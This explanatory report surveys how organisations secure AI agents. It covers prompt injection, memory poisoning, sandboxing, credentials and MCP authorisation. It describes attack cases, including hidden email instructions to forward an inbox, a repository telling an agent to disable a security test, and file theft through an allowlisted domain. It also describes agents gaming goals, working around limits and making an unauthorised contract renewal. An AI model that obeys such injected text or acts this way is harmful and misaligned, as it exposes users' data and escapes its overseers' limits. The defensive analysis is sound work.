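# How organisations secure AI agents, and which defences have become standard

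## What are organisations securing, and against what?

AI agent security is the practice of keeping AI agents from doing harm, whether under an attacker's control or through their own bad choices. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools on behalf of a user or organisation. Organisations use agents to sort mail, write and run code, answer support tickets and file expenses. Agents need to read the organisation's data and change things in its systems to do these tasks, so an agent that goes wrong could expose that data or damage those systems.

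The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought public advice on securing agents in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request describes an agent as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. It covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excludes ordinary chatbots and attackers' use of agents as hacking tools, which is a different problem from protecting an organisation's own agents.

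### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot open a file or send a message on its own. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into action and manages its prompts, memory, tools and sequence of steps. A tool is any outside function the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a database, a browser or a command line. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools and data sources. Memory is what the agent keeps from one step or session to the next, such as preferences, summaries of documents and notes on what worked. Credentials are the keys and tokens the agent uses to prove that it may access a mailbox or a database. All of this runs in an environment, such as an employee's laptop or a cloud server, which determines the files and networks the agent can reach.

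*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, describes how these parts work together in a cycle. The model receives the developer's system prompt and the user's request, and the agent may also fetch reference documents. The model may reason in writing about what to do next before it generates a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the parameters. The tool runs and returns its result as text, which is added to everything the model has received so far, and the cycle begins again.

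Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an everyday case in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). A user asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photograph, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses a category and files the claim. When the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent, which does not have the expense policy, asks whether to fetch it from the company's shared drive before trying again. A chatbot could have explained how to fill in the form, but a person would have had to file the claims. A fixed automation script could have filed them, but it would have stopped at the rejected hotel bill unless its programmer had planned for that case.

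People can read a script to see what it might do, and a chatbot's output has no consequences until a person acts on it. An agent has neither safeguard by default, and it might do anything its tools and credentials allow.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

A language model works from its context, a single run of text that holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned. Wang and colleagues class the instructions and the request as trusted and the tool results as untrusted, since anyone may have written the web page or message that a tool fetched. While a conventional program can take different kinds of input through separate channels, a language model processes the whole context as one sequence. Developers put markers between the pieces, but the markers are also text, so a passage from an untrusted source can imitate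 a trusted one. On their account, a successful attack works through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text counts towards the next, by shifting weight from the developer's instructions to the attacker's text.

Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in content that the agent reads during its task. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* emphasises that the instructions come from a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI. Definitions vary. The Frontier Model Forum also counts malicious text that a user types in directly. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its maker would rather it did not. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison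 (2025) complains that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection because they see it as an embarrassment for the model vendor rather than a problem of their own.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. A website is vulnerable to SQL injection if it builds database commands by pasting in whatever visitors type. If a visitor types a fragment of the command language (SQL), the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they write the command in advance and leave gaps for the values. The database engine treats anything in a gap as a value, never as a command.

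In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, the centre's technical director for platforms research, David C, calls the comparison dangerous. He argues that the fix for SQL injection works only because a database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model makes no such distinction and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the tokens before it. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score each CV, and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. Developers can train the model to favour instructions over data, label the data as data, or scan it for attacks, but these measures all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Blocking known phrases is even weaker, because an attacker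 can keep rewording the attack.

So he suggests a different comparison, with the security concept of a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that the people who build on it can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

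This argument is based on how current models work and does not rule out a future design that keeps the two apart. David C says in one place that developers cannot remove the risk, and more cautiously in another that there is a good chance they will never fix it the way they fixed SQL injection. Companies with a strong interest in a fix have not announced one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI calls deterministic guarantees against the attack "challenging" and expects the work to take years. The attacks have also become harder to spot. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories, more than a blunt order to ignore previous instructions.

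### The email agent

The Frontier Model Forum illustrates the danger with an agent that handles a user's email. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. The model calls the mailbox tool, which returns the text of each new message. One, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to an address the stranger controls. These instructions are now in the model's context alongside the user's request. If the model follows them, its next tool calls search the inbox and send the results. The mailbox accepts both calls because the credentials are valid and the agent has permission to read and send email. Every component except the model has worked as intended, and the user, who still receives the summary, may not notice anything wrong.

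Willison calls the combination that makes such a theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The email agent has all three through a single tool. The inbox is private, anyone who knows the address can put text into it, and the send function can carry data out. Removing any one of the three stops the attack. The Frontier Model Forum gives a way to restrict each: the agent can be limited to processing mail from trusted senders, seeing only part of the inbox, or writing only to approved recipients. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful. For example, a sales team's assistant that cannot read mail from strangers will miss messages from new customers.

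External communication is the easiest of the three to overlook. An agent with no mailbox may still request a web page, load an image from a remote address or show the user a link to click, and Willison notes that each can carry stolen data to an attacker. He also faults MCP for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. A tool that reads private files and a tool that fetches web pages may each look harmless to the person who installs it, but an agent with both can meet all three conditions.

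The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an agent can pass it and still be dangerous. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files can do damage without any way to send data out. The broader measure is the blast radius, the harm an agent could still do after the enforced controls have worked. If the email agent can access only one folder, cannot delete anything, and can write only to colleagues, a hidden instruction may still take over the model. But the worst the agent can then do through the mailbox is show colleagues the contents of that folder or send them something false.

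Anthropic (2026), in its reply to NIST's request, makes the same comparison using a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network addresses an agent can reach. A model may fall for the same injection in a tight sandbox with few tools or with wide access to files and stored credentials, but the consequences differ. The company advises organisations to spend less effort asking whether an attacker can compromise a model and more on how much damage would follow. This advice suits a firm that sells models, since it draws attention away from their weaknesses, but David C gives much the same advice from the government side. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an account by its engineers, reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage keeps growing with each new capability and permission.

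### Poisoned memory, compromised tools and harm without an attacker

A hidden instruction can take effect long after an agent reads it, because many agents update their own memory as they work. In memory poisoning, an attacker places misleading content in a document that the agent will process, so that the agent saves it. Anthropic explains that the usual defences miss this because a filter checks the document when it comes in and finds nothing wrong. When the agent acts on the saved note much later, the action looks like ordinary reasoning from information it already trusts. Anything that persists between sessions can be poisoned, including project instruction files and the working folders of scheduled agents, and the agent loads it again at every start. An agent can also corrupt its memory without an attacker, by saving a mistaken inference or an outdated fact and continuing to treat it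 as settled.

Organisations have long guarded against malicious code in suppliers' software by inspecting it and staying on a fixed version. An agent's tools also return text straight into the model's context, so a compromised tool can inject instructions as well as run code. Anthropic considers remotely hosted tools more dangerous than locally installed ones, because the operator can change a remote tool's behaviour after a customer has approved it, while a local tool stays at a version the customer can examine. Even a tool without malicious code can deliver hostile text. For example, a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, can pass every malware check and still load a project description that contains malicious instructions into the context. Attackers can also get their tools chosen more often by describing them persuasively, because models pick tools partly by their written descriptions.

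The last point comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of its scenarios shows how a small weakness in a tool becomes a large one. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then do everything the agent is allowed to do, including changing contracts and approving payments. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent using its own permissions.

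That scenario is hypothetical, and Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that its own list of threats came from research and testing, not from observed incidents. The evidence for prompt injection was firmer by then. Willison had already listed more than a dozen commercial products on which researchers had demonstrated it.

An agent can also do harm when no one has attacked it and it has stayed within its permissions. Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only the emails that this person sent in the last month, but the agent deletes everything that arrived in the last month and everything the person ever sent. The case is awkward because the wording supports the agent's reading at least as well as the user's. Nothing malfunctioned, the agent had permission to delete mail,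 and there was no malicious text for a filter to catch.

The same document describes two further cases that involve more ingenuity. An agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another, without access to the personnel system, works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it was allowed to read. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a related failure called specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats the purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible switches off security updates because they require restarts. Better models will not necessarily make such failures rarer. Anthropic's engineers find that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are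 also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid.

Anthropic argues that the existing NIST frameworks have no category for such cases, since they cover only outside attackers and people who deliberately misuse the system. The standard US definition of a security incident depends on acts "without lawful authority", and here the user had granted the authority. The criticism is fair to the older documents but less so to the request Anthropic was answering, in which NIST names the behaviour of uncompromised models as a class of risk. Even there, the harm has to threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and it is hard to say which of these the salary example breaches.

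### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

The defences against all of this come in two kinds. A deterministic control is a rule enforced by ordinary software outside the model, which gives the same result whatever the model's input. A probabilistic control relies on a model's judgement, so it fails some of the time. Safety training is probabilistic, and so are classifiers, which are models trained to recognise and flag attacks.

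For the email agent, a deterministic control might be a rule in the mail system that rejects any outgoing message to an address not on a list. Egress control is a more general version that restricts where data may be sent from the agent's environment. A stranger's message does not change the list, however persuasive it is. A probabilistic control might instead be a classifier that reads each incoming message and estimates whether it contains an attack. It may stop most attacks, and it can do so without preventing the user from emailing new people. But it can also make mistakes, and an attacker may keep rewording a message until the classifier misses it. Willison therefore distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which he writes is a failing grade in web application security.

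The same rule can be either kind of safeguard, depending on whether it is written in the prompt or enforced by the harness. In the expenses example, Anthropic describes a harness that might tell Claude never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. If that rule is a line in the prompt, the model will usually comply, but an injected instruction may cause it not to. If the harness withholds the submission until the user clicks a button, nothing in the context can override it. Knowing that a vendor has a safeguard is therefore of little use to an organisation unless it also knows which kind it is.

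Deterministic controls enforce rules that people write, and those rules may be too broad or out of date. In another of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up. An attacker who has compromised one component uses those old approvals to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check each time. A fixed rule also can't easily tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one when the agent has permission to delete. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining deterministic controls with detection, because deterministic controls alone may reduce usefulness too much, and detection alone is not enough while research on prompt injection is still maturing.

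### Who controls which layer

No single party can apply all of these controls. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work among model developers, the organisations that deploy agents, the providers of tools and harnesses, and users. It also includes third parties that agents deal with, such as shops and websites, which may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.

| Party | What it controls | What it cannot settle alone |
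|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and often the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs | Which data and permissions the agent will have in use |
| Deploying organisation | Sandbox, network rules, credentials, choice of tools, monitoring and logs | How readily the model follows an injected instruction |
| Tool or harness provider | What each function can do, how narrowly a customer can restrict it, and when the software changes | Which other tools the same agent can call |
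| User | Which accounts to connect, what to ask for, which actions to approve | Whether the content that the agent reads contains an attack |

One company often fills several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains models, sells agents that run on them and reviews a directory of outside tools. An organisation that writes its own harness around a model it has bought takes on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

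In the email example, the developer can make the model less likely to obey the stranger. The mailbox provider decides whether a customer can limit the agent to one folder or to approved recipients, and Anthropic describes support for such fine-grained limits as uneven. Where the option exists, the deploying organisation has to switch it on. The user decides whether to connect the mailbox, and the Frontier Model Forum observes that the potential damage grows with the permissions the user has granted. This gives a lot of responsibility to the person least able to judge the risk. Vendors have usually fixed the flaws that researchers found in their products by closing the channel through which data escaped, but Willison warns that vendors cannot protect people who combine tools themselves. Within an organisation, administrators can make that choice for users by deciding in advance which tools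 an agent may combine.

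## How is an agent confined to what it needs?

Restricting an agent's tools achieves little if one of them is a command line, because the agent can use it to run any program on the machine. A program normally has the same access as the person who started it, which on an employee's laptop may include every document, stored password and internal website the employee can open. To confine an agent, an organisation limits this access to what the task needs and enforces the limit with software outside the model.

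OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, offers two ways to judge how well an agent is confined. The first is its reachable surface, which is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The second is its "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious thing it can finish before an independent person or system has to make another decision.

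Confinement is most developed for coding agents, which read, write and run software. These agents are of little use without a command line, and many run on developers' own laptops. OpenAI and Anthropic document the limits on their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, in detail.

### Files, processes and network connections

When the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is on, the commands the agent runs can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any others the user has added. By default, those commands can still read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block, so a user or administrator has to name them.

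Some files inside the project folder also need protection, because the agent's own settings may be there. A command that could edit those settings could give the agent more permissions, or add a script for the harness to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code and Codex therefore make their settings folders wholly or partly read-only, even though the project folder is writable.

Commands also start other programs. A test suite may launch a script that launches another, and a rule that checks only the text of the original command will miss what those scripts do. The operating system can apply the sandbox to the running process and everything it starts, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, so the limits hold regardless of what the command appears to do.

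Claude Code blocks the command from reaching the network directly. Traffic must go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards it. The proxy checks the name of each requested host against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. It also blocks names that lead to local addresses, since an allowed name could otherwise give access to a service on the user's machine. Codex has an optional proxy with a similar check, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the check as best-effort. An attacker who controls a domain could change the address behind it after the check.

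Anthropic argues that file and network limits work only when used together. A hijacked agent with no network limits could send out the user's private keys, and one with no file limits could alter the system to give itself network access.

An agent that controls the user's own browser can act as the user on every site where they are signed in. An egress rule wouldn't stop this, because the traffic goes to approved sites. Giving the agent a separate browser with no saved logins does. The agent can still read public pages, and malicious text on them can still reach the model, but the agent can't open the user's mail or place an order. It also can't do any legitimate task that requires an account.

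By default, Codex's web searches return results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. This makes it harder for attackers to get the agent to read a page they control, although OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. In contrast, Claude Code's computer-use feature, which lets the model control the screen, runs on the user's actual desktop, where the main barrier is a permission prompt for each application.

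### Operating-system sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

The sandboxes described so far restrict individual programs on a machine the user also works on. They start quickly and can use the developer's existing tools. A container isolates a program further by giving it its own file system and its own view of what is running. These sandboxes and containers both rely on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to the hardware. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host.

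Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) argues that containers are unsafe for agents because they share a kernel. Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent that runs in the cloud, where many sessions may share a machine. The company warns that one compromised session can access the files, credentials and network connections of every other. The agent must first break out of its container through the kernel, as Cognition (2026) explained in an earlier post. The company considers such an escape a realistic threat because agents write their own code and try things nobody planned for.

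The Linux kernel gives attackers a lot to target. According to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation*, a post on the personal blog shayon.dev, it has roughly 340 system calls, which are the requests programs can make of it, and tens of millions of lines of code to handle them. A flaw in any of that code could affect every container on the machine.

Cognition, which sells an agent built on virtual machines, calls them the industry consensus for running untrusted code. Docker is best known for containers, but its *Isolation layers* describes a product that runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine with a separate kernel. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agents' work in isolated computing environments, such as virtual machines. Yet OpenAI runs the cloud version of Codex in containers, and Anthropic uses gVisor, a hardened type of container, for code that Claude runs in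 its chat product. The consensus is therefore weaker than Cognition suggests, at least among companies able to harden their containers.

Anthropic also reports that gVisor and the hypervisors it uses have been dependable, and that the failures were in parts its engineers had built around them. This is one company's experience and doesn't show that an ordinary container is safe. But it suggests that an organisation already using a well-tested form of isolation should next examine the exceptions it has made to that isolation.

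Virtual machines are also expensive to build and run. Cognition spent over a year building its own. Anthropic used one for Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, because a typical user can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe. The machine can access only the folders the user shares, and the user can limit a folder to reading, or to reading and writing without deleting. At first the whole agent ran inside the machine, so any start-up failure made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the harness out and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring.

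### Default settings in Codex and Claude Code

Codex and Claude Code use much the same technology on a developer's machine but start from opposite defaults.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | On | Off |
| Where commands can write | The workspace, including temporary folders | With the sandbox on: the project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds |
| Network access for commands | Off | With the sandbox on: no domains until someone approves them |
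| What needs permission | Edits outside the workspace, commands that use the network, and tool calls that the tool labels destructive | With the sandbox off: commands that the permission rules do not already allow. With it on: new domains and, in most modes, commands that leave the sandbox |
| What users can switch off | The sandbox and approvals, together or separately | The sandbox, its file limits alone, or prompts |
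| What administrators can enforce | Which sandbox modes users may choose | That the sandbox is on, that Claude Code will not start without it, and that blocked commands cannot run outside it |

Codex recommends its standard mode for folders under version control, where a user can undo changes, and a read-only mode for others. Users can bypass all these restrictions with a single option, which OpenAI labels dangerous. According to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page, the standard mode was still the recommended starting point in September 2026. Users of the desktop app had to enable full access in the settings before they could select it.

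A less obvious risk is that commands can connect to any destination if a user turns on network access for Codex without also turning on the proxy. OpenAI is stricter with its own staff, who must run Codex inside the sandbox with a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Even when a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, it covers shell commands but not the agent's built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers or hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. A domain list that stops a command from contacting a site does not stop the web tool from fetching a page there. Anthropic advises users who want everything behind one boundary to run the whole Claude Code process inside a sandbox or container.

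The sandbox can also fail to start without stopping the agent. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed, and on Windows it always does so unless the user runs it inside a Linux environment. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try to rerun it outside the sandbox. Usually a person or a classifier decides whether to allow this, but in the mode that skips permission prompts, the command runs without approval. That mode also lets sandboxed commands connect to domains that nobody has approved, unless the list of approved domains is locked. Administrators can prevent all of these exceptions, but they have to know about each setting.

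### How sandboxing changes the number of prompts

Besides improving security, a sandbox can reduce how often an agent interrupts the user. If the operating system already limits what a command can do, the harness does not need to ask the user before running it. Anthropic found that its sandbox reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but it gives no details of how it measured this. The figure applies only to people who turn the sandbox on.

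In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The researchers call the snapshot illustrative and note that the proportions depend on the work and the settings. It is not a before-and-after comparison like Anthropic's, because it does not show how many of the 9,280 actions would have caused an approval prompt without a sandbox.

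Neither figure measures how much harm the sandbox prevented. But approval prompts affect security, because people who tire of them look for ways around them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes in that language. Others switch to full access. Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer, says Codex originally had no sandbox on Windows, so users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. OpenAI has since built a sandbox for Windows.

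### A parser bug and a malicious repository

OpenAI's August guide gives an example of how these limits combine with others. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser (a program that breaks text into parts a computer can process) whose code is in a private repository. The agent has permission to read that code, to run the tests the company has approved, and to submit its fix as a draft pull request (a proposed change for others to review), but it may not bypass security controls or put code into production. The repository, however, contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved dependency (a package of outside code) and disable a security test.

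OpenAI names the controls that should contain the attack. The table goes through them step by step, which OpenAI does not do, and adds the effect of a sandbox with network access turned off.

| Step | What stops it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the malicious text | Nothing, because it has to read the repository to fix the bug | The text is now in the model's context |
| The model decides to follow it | Training or instructions might, but OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence | The agent tries to carry out the attack |
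| The agent installs the dependency | The dependency policy rejects the package, and the sandbox prevents the download | The agent wastes time trying |
| The agent disables the security test | Repository rules block the unsafe change | The agent can still edit its working copy |
| The agent merges the change into the main code | Its permissions allow it to propose a change, not merge one | A harmful proposal may reach a reviewer |
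| Hostile code sends the private source elsewhere | Egress control blocks unapproved destinations | Approved destinations stay open |

The sandbox does not protect the security test, because the test is in the folder the agent needs to edit. The repository has to enforce that protection. OpenAI therefore advises organisations to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so that a payment system enforces spending limits and a repository blocks unsafe changes.

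If all the controls work, the worst result is a bad draft, and logs of the agent's attempted actions would help the security team investigate. However, the example is hypothetical, and OpenAI reports no test of it. It also assumes that someone has already written a dependency policy and repository rules that cover this attack.

### Permitted channels, escape routes and lost usefulness

A sandbox can't detect when an agent misuses a permitted channel. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher found a way to steal files from Claude Cowork. Hidden instructions in a shared folder led Claude to upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went through Anthropic's own servers, which were on the allowlist because the product needs them. Anthropic now treats allowing a domain as permission to use every function on that domain, and its proxy accepts only requests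 that carry the current session's credentials. Few organisations can add such a check for every site on their allowlists. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as github.com may also let data out.

Limits on sending also come too late to prevent some kinds of harm. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply stops the agent from sending one unchecked, but by then it has already read sensitive records and may be able to disclose them another way. The organisation also has to restrict what the agent can read.

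A harness is not a sandbox. It may add restrictions, but OpenAI points out that isolation depends on the environment in which it runs. Part of Claude Code's harness sits outside the sandbox and decides whether each command runs inside it. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead to a command running outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so no outside process had the authority to grant an exception.

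Exceptions exist because tight limits stop legitimate work. Docker does not run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database connections fail there, even to an approved host. A user can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access. If the exempt command runs a script from the project folder, the agent can rewrite that script first to run any code outside the sandbox.

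OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with ordinary work can drive people to less closely governed tools. It recommends starting with a narrow purpose and widening access as evidence grows that the limits work. When a control blocks a task, the people running the agent should be able to see which control it was and what would justify an exception. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature in Codex that allows narrower exceptions. A team can let an agent edit a project and contact a few named sites while keeping it out of the files where developers often store passwords.

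## How is an agent identified and authorised?

A sandbox limits what an agent can do on the machine where it runs. But much of an agent's work happens elsewhere, in mailboxes, payment systems and shared drives, where its permissions depend largely on the credentials it presents, which often belong to a person.

### Agents that use a person's login

According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), the most pressing threat to agents is people sharing their own credentials with them, rather than a new kind of attack. The foundation is a non-profit that maintains standards for signing in to online services, and one of its community groups wrote the response. The group has seen users give agents their passwords, API keys (fixed codes that let a program use a service) and session cookies (small files that keep a browser signed in).

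Its members describe private equity firms whose AI assistants sign in to email and document stores as one of the partners, to research companies the firm may buy. At insurance companies, agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. The logs in both cases show a person doing the work, so if a claim is wrongly refused, an investigator can't tell from them whether the adjuster or the agent refused it. Sharing a login also makes stolen accounts harder to spot, because detection software looks for activity that doesn't fit the account holder's habits, and the agent's activity is mixed in with theirs.

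The group gives no figures for how common this is, and its members include security vendors, who benefit from concern about identity. Its explanation is still believable. Companies give their identity teams days to connect an agent when the work needs months, so the teams reuse existing API keys. Members found one system in live use that stored tokens (temporary credentials) valid for four months, while the group wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes. Model vendors have not made this easier. OpenAI's August guide tells organisations to avoid giving agents long-lived keys, but in March the OpenID Foundation noted that direct access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still required an API key.

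### A valid login and an unauthorised contract

Giving the agent its own login would fix the logs, but it would not settle what the agent is allowed to do. OpenAI illustrates this with an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep working. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the agent's limit. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do.

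An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone first. A conventional program would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. The agent may pay because the renewal appears to help with its task, and every system involved will accept the payment. Authentication, which establishes who or what is acting, has worked correctly, but authorisation, which determines what that actor may do, has failed.

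OpenAI's solution is to limit the agent's authority to its task and require independent approval for new commitments. The agent can still process routine invoices without human involvement. But someone has to turn "process the invoices" into permissions that software can check, and a payment system may not be able to distinguish a renewal from other bills from the same vendor.

### From agent identity to revocation

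OpenAI's guide and a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, propose similar replacements for the shared login. The draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), applies existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. One of the draft's six authors works at OpenAI, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent evidence. The others work for Amazon's cloud business and for companies that sell identity or security products.

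Suppose a finance manager asks the invoice agent to pay this week's approved invoices. The agent first needs its own identity. The organisation assigns it a unique identifier and gives each running copy a credential, which the copy uses to prove cryptographically that it controls the identifier. Before issuing the credential, the identity system can check the agent's software and the machine it runs on. The credential expires after a short time, and the system replaces it automatically.

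The manager's request then creates a task token, which ties the job to both the agent and the manager and can record what the job permits. When the agent needs the payment system, the harness exchanges this token for a narrower credential that works only for this kind of action in that system and expires quickly. A thief who copied that credential could not use it to read the manager's email. The organisation can also refuse the exchange before the agent reaches the payment system.

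Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never have access to these credentials. The software around the model, called the harness, presents them instead, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them. An injection can still make the model request a harmful payment, which the harness would send with a valid credential.

The payment system therefore has to check for itself which agent is acting, for whom, and whether the action is within the task. An action outside the task needs new authorisation. Under the draft, a user can't give this by clicking "allow" in the agent's own window. The confirmation has to go through the authorisation server, which issues access tokens and might send a notification to the manager's phone. The draft acknowledges that the existing standard for such notifications does not fit well when the need for approval arises mid-task.

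The agent's assignment, which the draft calls its "mission", usually arrives in ordinary language. Someone or something must translate it into permissions before the agent requests access, but how to do so is outside the draft's scope. In the invoice example, if the translation gives the agent general permission to pay approved vendors, every later check will let the renewal through.

The last part is revocation, which requires both stopping the agent and cancelling its credentials. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may leave valid tokens with other services, while cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. Some services check a token without contacting the server that issued it, so they may accept a cancelled token until it expires. The draft addresses this with alerts that let one service tell others that a session has ended or an account has become risky. Short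 token lifetimes limit the damage if an alert does not arrive.

If an agent has its own identity, the organisation can revoke its access without affecting any other agent or cutting off the employee, as it would with a shared login. Separate identities also improve the logs. The draft requires them to record, among other things, the agent, the person it acted for, what it asked to do and whether the system allowed it.

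### What existing standards supply, and where delegation breaks them

Identifying and authorising an agent mostly relies on OAuth 2.0, the usual way of letting an application use someone's account without knowing their password. The application sends the user to the authorisation server, where they sign in and approve access. The server returns a code, which the application exchanges for an access token to present to the service that holds the data. For an agent, the token can carry the agent's identifier in one field and the user's in another, so the service can consider both when deciding what to allow.

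OpenID Connect adds a standard way to confirm who the user is. Workload identity does the same for running software. The best-known version is SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each program a cryptographic identity and keeps renewing its keys, so nobody has to store a permanent secret. Kasselman and colleagues describe it as widely deployed and mature. Established technology can therefore already handle the case of one person, one agent and one service.

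Identifying and authorising agents becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. A person's assistant might hand a request to a specialised agent, which then calls an outside service. According to the OpenID Foundation, the service may be able to identify only the last agent in the chain, not the person who made the request. An attacker who can impersonate several agents also gains their combined permissions, such as reading email and moving money. The foundation wants each handover to reduce what the next agent may do.

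Transaction tokens are meant to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token. A service that receives an access token exchanges it for one that is tied to a single transaction and contains details such as the amount. An attacker who finds the new token in a log file can't use it to make a larger payment or start a different one. But in March the OpenID Foundation reported that few systems had implemented the specification.

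Agents that serve several people raise a different problem, because OAuth is designed for one person granting access to one application. The foundation gives the example of an agent in a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions. If the agent may use only what all twelve can see, adding one junior member could make it nearly useless. If it may use anything that any of them can see, it could show confidential files to the junior member. OAuth cannot express either rule.

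Existing standards also don't capture how an agent is set up to behave. Two agents with the same software and model may act very differently if their system prompts differ, but an identity based on the software would be the same for both. It is also unsettled whether an agent should keep its identity after an update.

When agents work across company boundaries, each company has to decide whose agents and tools to trust. Many do this with lists compiled by hand. The OpenID Foundation proposes that companies instead agree on a few trusted authorities, which would vouch for others through signed records that software can check. It offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one way to do this, and acknowledges that the approach would not stop prompt injection.

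### Authorisation in MCP

MCP adapts OAuth to the connection between an agent and its tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's software that calls them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, a protected MCP server refuses a client that has no token and directs it to an authorisation server. The MCP server should also list the scopes (named permissions, such as reading files) that the request needs. The user then signs in and approves, and the client receives a token.

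The client must specify which server it wants the token for, and the server must reject any token issued for a different one. The server also must not pass the client's token on to another service. For example, if a user connects a weather tool and a file store, a malicious weather tool can't use the token it received to open the user's files, because the file store will reject that token.

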